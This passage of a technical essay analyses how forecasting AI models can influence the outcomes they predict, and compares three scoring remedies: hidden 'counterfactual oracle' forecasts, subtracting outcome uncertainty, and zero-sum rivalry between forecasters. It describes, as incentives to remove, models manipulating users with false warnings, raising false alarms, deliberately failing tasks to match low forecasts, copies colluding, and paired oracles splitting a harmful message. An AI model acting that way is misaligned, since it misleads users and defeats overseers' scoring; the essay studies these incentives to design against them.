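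In a working hospital, the agent's choice of tests could affect the recorded diagnosis. If it assigns appendicitis a high probability and never orders the scan that would reveal a different condition, doctors may record appendicitis and the agent's confidence will look justified. Developers could reduce this by scoring the agent against a diagnosis from doctors who have not seen its advice and can order their own tests.

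A language model that forecasts survival and recommends treatment can influence the outcome more directly, because the treatment can change whether the patient survives. To test this influence, researchers would have to withhold the model's whole answer, not just the stated probability, since a sentence such as "further treatment is unlikely to help" could have the same effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial that randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without access to a language model. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with access and 74% without. But the doctors worked on standardised cases, so the trial could not measure whether the model's advice changed what happened to patients.

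## Three ways to stop paying for predictable outcomes

Most of the bad incentives in the earlier sections come from the predictability term, −p(1 − p). Scoring rules with exponential stakes shrink the resulting errors but don't remove the incentive. Three other proposals are meant to remove it: scoring only forecasts that nobody reads, subtracting an estimate of the outcome's uncertainty, and scoring two forecasters against each other.

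### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

In AI safety, an "oracle" is an AI system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design meant to stop a very capable oracle from using its answers to manipulate its readers. The design hides a small random share of the oracle's forecasts from everyone, and a computer scores them once the outcome is known. The oracle gets zero points for every other forecast, and people read those forecasts afterwards.

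Let q be the share of hidden forecasts and p₀ the probability of the event when nobody reads the forecast. The expected Brier score is

q[−(c − p₀)² − p₀(1 − p₀)].

The predictability term is still there, but the forecaster can't change it, because a hidden forecast can't affect p₀. This restores McCarthy's assumption, so the best report is c = p₀.

The model therefore predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the forecast was public, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

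A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast gets a forecast of 6 and then earns 7.8. The only forecast that would still be correct after publication is 10.5. So 6 is an honest report of what the company would have earned without the forecast, but not of what it will earn.

For warnings, people often need to know what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In the Covid example, the model would forecast many cases, policymakers would impose distancing, and the outbreak would not happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about risks in general, since people who ask about a future danger hope to prevent it. But publishing the forecast can still do harm. If the risk of a bank run were 80% without a forecast, the newspaper would publish 80%, and depositors' reactions would raise the risk to 82.1%, even though the model would gain nothing from the increase.

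Chan's audits aim for the same number, but here the outcomes of the hidden cases replace the auditor. Those outcomes also show how much the forecasts influence events, as do the outcomes of patients whose doctors did not see a risk estimate.

The choice of which forecasts to hide must not depend on the forecasts' values. A hospital might hide some low estimates of risk but always show doctors the high ones, because hiding a high estimate would be dangerous. Every high estimate would then get zero points, the best possible Brier score, so the model could improve its score by raising false alarms.

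The computer also needs an outcome that it can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the forecast is hidden. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which they act on the second one's answer. This condition is hard to meet when several companies publish forecasts of the same events.

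Hiding forecasts also slows learning. If a developer hides one forecast in a hundred, the model has to make a million forecasts to learn from 10,000 outcomes, the number of questions in Turtel and colleagues' first dataset.

The method is otherwise close to ordinary training. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* equates it with a model that keeps learning from a random sample of the cases it handles. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano describes a version in which the developer picks the sample only after the model has answered. A model that knew beforehand which forecasts would count could answer the others carelessly. A random sample also matches the questions people are asking now better than settled questions do.

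Han and colleagues' system came close to this design, but it published no forecasts, so their results don't show how hidden and published forecasts would differ.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which forecasts are hidden only in the system's internal planning. The system works out which answer would be best if nobody read it, and people then read every answer. This avoids withholding real forecasts, but developers must be able to edit the system's planning, which they cannot do with an ordinary language model.

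Hiding the forecast helps when the model gives advice. If the model is scored only on cases where the user never sees its advice, it can't steer the user's choice of plan in those cases. The scores then reward honesty about every plan that users sometimes choose on their own. Hiding the forecast does not help when the model chooses the answer or carries out the task, because the model can still fail on purpose.

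### Subtracting the outcome's own uncertainty

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the predictability term from the score. Under the Brier score, this leaves the squared distance (c − p)², which they call the divergence. Their fifth theorem shows that if a correct forecast exists, it minimizes this distance. The theorem applies to any kind of influence on the outcome, including influence that bypasses the choice of action.

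The developer doesn't know p, but can estimate the distance from repeated outcomes. Suppose that a model states c, that n independent runs follow from this same forecast, and that a share p̂ of them succeed. For a single action, Boeken and colleagues' estimate is

(p̂ − c)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The model's score is this number with its sign reversed. The first part alone would be too large on average, because p̂ differs from p by chance. The second part estimates the excess and removes it. With ten runs, four successes and a forecast of 50%, the estimate is

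(0.4 − 0.5)² − (0.4 × 0.6)/9 = 0.01 − 0.0267 ≈ −0.017.

A squared distance can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate of one sometimes has to be. If the forecast is exactly right, the true distance is zero, so any estimates above zero must be balanced by estimates below it. Here are the possible results of ten runs when both the forecast and the true probability are 50%:

| Successes in ten runs | Probability | Estimated squared distance |
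|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | −0.028 |
| 4 or 6 | 41.0% | −0.017 |
| 3 or 7 | 23.4% | 0.017 |
| 2 or 8 | 8.8% | 0.072 |
| 1 or 9 | 2.0% | 0.150 |
| 0 or 10 | 0.2% | 0.250 |

Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average exactly zero.

The method needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, because a single outcome gives no way to separate the forecaster's error from chance. With two, the formula reduces to (c − y₁)(c − y₂), the product of the two errors. Since the runs are independent, the average of this product is (c − p)², the squared distance.

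Boeken and colleagues simulated samples of 2 to 46 outcomes and confirmed that their formula is unbiased and that an estimate without the correction is not. They point out that noise in the estimate doesn't change which forecast is best. The noise still matters for training, because in the example above the estimate typically varies by about 0.037, almost as much as the average penalty of 0.04 for a forecast that is 20 percentage points off.

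Under this score, the newspaper's three honest forecasts of a bank run all average zero. The model no longer gains by predicting a run with certainty, but it also gains nothing by choosing 10% over 90%. The score doesn't help in the Covid example either, where no single forecast is correct. The best report is still 50%, and the outbreak still happens.

When the model gives advice, it no longer has an incentive to steer the user. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honest advice and the false warning about plan A now both score zero, so the model has no incentive to be honest either. Randomised choice with divided scores would penalise the lie.

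With this score, there is also no need to choose between performatively stable and performatively optimal forecasts. An honest forecast, if one exists, is both, because it has no error and the score measures only error. Boeken and colleagues prove that with conditional forecasts, a single round of retraining can produce this honest forecast. This requires enough data, some chance of each action being taken, and forecasts that affect outcomes only through the action.

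### Repeating an agent's task

Boeken and colleagues' formula seems well suited to language models that carry out tasks, though they do not discuss such models. A developer could copy a coding agent just after it states a 30% chance of success, then let ten copies finish the task separately. By contrast, most public events happen only once, and no bank can face the same forecast ten times.

If a developer tried to get around this by grouping different events that received the same forecast, the formula would compare that forecast with the group's average success rate. A model could then get a perfect average score by stating its overall accuracy for every question. Repeating the same task prevents this, because a model that states its overall accuracy of 60% loses 0.09 points on a task with a 90% success rate.

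This score gives an agent no reason to succeed, because an agent that forecasts 0% and always fails scores as well as one that forecasts 100% and always succeeds. The developer therefore has to add a reward for correctness. If the agent plans its forecast and its effort together, any positive reward is enough, because all accurate forecasts score the same.

But if the agent's forecast is too low, it can score higher by deliberately failing some of the time. Suppose it forecasts 30% and then finds it can always succeed. With one point for success and an equal weight on the distance, succeeding in every run earns 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 on average, while succeeding in only 80% of runs earns 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Success must earn at least two points to remove this incentive for every possible forecast, twice as many as with the ordinary Brier score.

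### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes giving each forecaster its own score minus its rival's. Suppose that two forecasters state a and b for the same event, which has probability p. Under the Brier score, the first one's expected total is

[−(a − p)² − p(1 − p)] − [−(b − p)² − p(1 − p)] = (b − p)² − (a − p)².

The predictability term cancels because both forecasters predict the same event. Under any other proper rule, G(p) cancels in the same way. With more than two forecasters, each gets its own score minus the average of the others'.

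In Othman and Sandholm's example, plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%. Suppose that the user judges each plan by its more favourable forecast and then chooses the plan that looks best:

| First adviser's forecasts for A and B | Second adviser's forecasts for A and B | Plan chosen | First adviser's average score | Second adviser's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0 | 0 |
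| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50%, 51% | 50%, 25% | B | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 | 0 |

If only one adviser understates plan A, that adviser no longer changes the user's choice and loses points to its rival. If both understate it, the user takes the worse plan, but either adviser could gain 0.09 points by telling the truth about plan A. The user has to believe the more favourable forecast because, if they believed the less favourable one, neither adviser could correct the false warning alone.

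Hudson's main theorem generalises the example. It concerns equilibria, in which no forecaster can raise its expected score by changing only its own forecasts. If there are at least two forecasters and all of them know the true probabilities, the user takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every forecast for that action is honest. The forecasters can also be honest about the rejected actions in equilibrium, but they have no strict incentive to be.

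The proof uses the fact that every forecaster's expected score in equilibrium is zero. If the user takes an overrated action, at least one forecaster can score above zero by forecasting it honestly, without changing the choice. If all forecasters underrate the best action, any of them can score above zero by correcting its forecast. So neither situation can be an equilibrium.

Users may not want to ignore the less favourable forecast when two forecasters disagree. Hudson shows that with exactly two forecasters, a user who ranks actions by expected benefit can average the forecasts instead. The user can also pick one forecaster at random and follow its advice. If the user wants honest forecasts for other actions too, they only need to choose at random among actions they would be willing to take, so they never have to risk a disastrous one.

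The method also works with long lists of actions. The user can ask about the two halves of the list, keep the better half and repeat, so a thousand actions need about ten comparisons. This makes it practical to describe each action in detail.

Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this form of scoring gives such a guarantee, though points that depend only on the other forecasters' reports can be added. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem does not cover payment by results, because that favours some outcomes over others.

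### When the rivals know different things

Honesty here depends largely on the assumption that both advisers have the same knowledge. Suppose that plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 40%, but the second adviser wrongly believes that plan B has only 10%. If the first adviser is honest, the user takes plan A and both advisers score zero. If the first adviser instead states 51% for plan B, the user takes plan B. The first adviser is then off by 11 percentage points and the second by 30, so the first gains 0.30² − 0.11² ≈ 0.078 points.

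The better-informed adviser still has an incentive to steer users, but now towards plans that its rival misjudges, whether or not their outcomes are predictable. Two copies of one model are less likely to differ in how well informed they are, and Hudson considers the assumption less worrying for them.

The forecasters must not carry out the task themselves either. If an agent gives itself a 30% chance of success and its rival gives it 50%, the agent scores 0.4 points less by succeeding than by failing, because the lower forecast is more accurate if the agent fails. Shi and colleagues found the same incentive in prediction markets. As with repeated runs, success has to be worth at least two points to remove this incentive in every case.

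When a forecast is published, the order of the forecasts matters. If the rival reads the published number c before making its own private forecast, and knows how people will react, its best forecast is f(c). The rival then makes no error, so the publisher's expected score is −(c − f(c))². Boeken and colleagues estimate this distance from repeated outcomes, so a well-informed rival could replace the repetitions when an event happens only once. Here too, if several forecasts are honest, the score gives the publisher no reason to prefer one over another.

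### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested two versions of the competition in the earlier toy environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. In the exact version, the network competed with a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson switched off random parts of the network (a technique called dropout) to get two slightly different forecasts, and trained each against the other.

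Both versions made forecasts more accurate for the chosen actions and for all actions together, and the user's benefit kept rising instead of levelling off. The network trained without competition was still more accurate on the actions it had steered the user to take.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the user. The exact competition worked about as well as training that treated the user's choice as given. The algebra implies this, since the frozen copy gains as much as the network from any change in predictability. The dropout version removed the steering faster and more completely than training that treated the choice as given, and it benefited the user more. Its advantage over the exact version was not statistically significant.

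The main results were similar when Hudson used the Brier score instead of the log score, averaged the forecasts or added more forecasters. But the two competitors always came from the same network, so the experiments provide little evidence about competitors with very different knowledge.

### Copies that might cooperate

If two forecasters' scores always add up to zero, the pair can neither gain nor lose points by cooperating. Two copies of a model that both understate plan A each score zero, just as they would for honest advice. Hudson's theorem rules this out because either copy could gain by telling the truth alone. But identical copies may not act on that incentive, since each could expect the other to answer as it does. Any answer they share then earns zero, so the model has no reason to prefer the honest one.

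Training can avoid this problem by holding the copy's forecast fixed, as Hudson did, so that a more accurate forecast still scores higher than the copy's. It is an open question whether a trained model would keep treating its copy's answer as fixed. The copies may also share an incentive outside the score, such as a reward when users approve a plan. That reward does not cancel, so both could gain by overstating the plan's chances.

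Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a related danger with two oracles that are limited to short answers. Each could supply half of a harmful message if people can't check one answer until they have the other.

Hudson's results come only from the toy environment, and as of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial of this competition on language models. Some training methods already resemble it, such as Han and colleagues' method, which subtracts the group's average score. But subtracting the average does not cancel the predictability term when each attempt at a task has its own outcome, as in Hathidara's experiments. To test the competition, researchers could train advisers on software plans, then run the rejected plans on separate copies of the system to see whether the advisers had misjudged them.

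### Choosing between the three

The proposals differ in what they require and in which kinds of influence they deal with:

| | Score unread forecasts | Subtract the uncertainty | Score two forecasters against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | Outcomes that a computer can check while the forecast stays hidden | At least two independent outcomes from the same forecast, for each action taken | A second forecaster with the same knowledge |
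| Main cost | Withheld forecasts and slower learning | Repeated runs and noisy scores | A second set of forecasts |
| The model's own answers and tasks | Does not prevent deliberate failure | Needs a reward for success | Needs a reward for success |
| Published forecasts | Removes the incentive, but forecasts a world without the publication | Removes the incentive if an honest forecast exists | Removes the incentive if an honest forecast exists and the rival forecasts second |
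| Advice between plans | Rewards honesty about plans that users choose unaided | Removes the gain from steering, but not all false warnings | Leads to the best plan in equilibrium |

Repeated runs suit a coding agent because a developer can easily restart its task. For advice, a rival is more useful because it can expose a false warning about a plan that nobody would otherwise try.

For a public event that happens once, the developer can hide some forecasts or add a rival that forecasts second, but these methods produce different numbers. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of a company, a model scored on unread forecasts would publish 6, and a model scored against a well-informed rival would publish 10.5. An investor who wants to know what the company will earn needs the second number.
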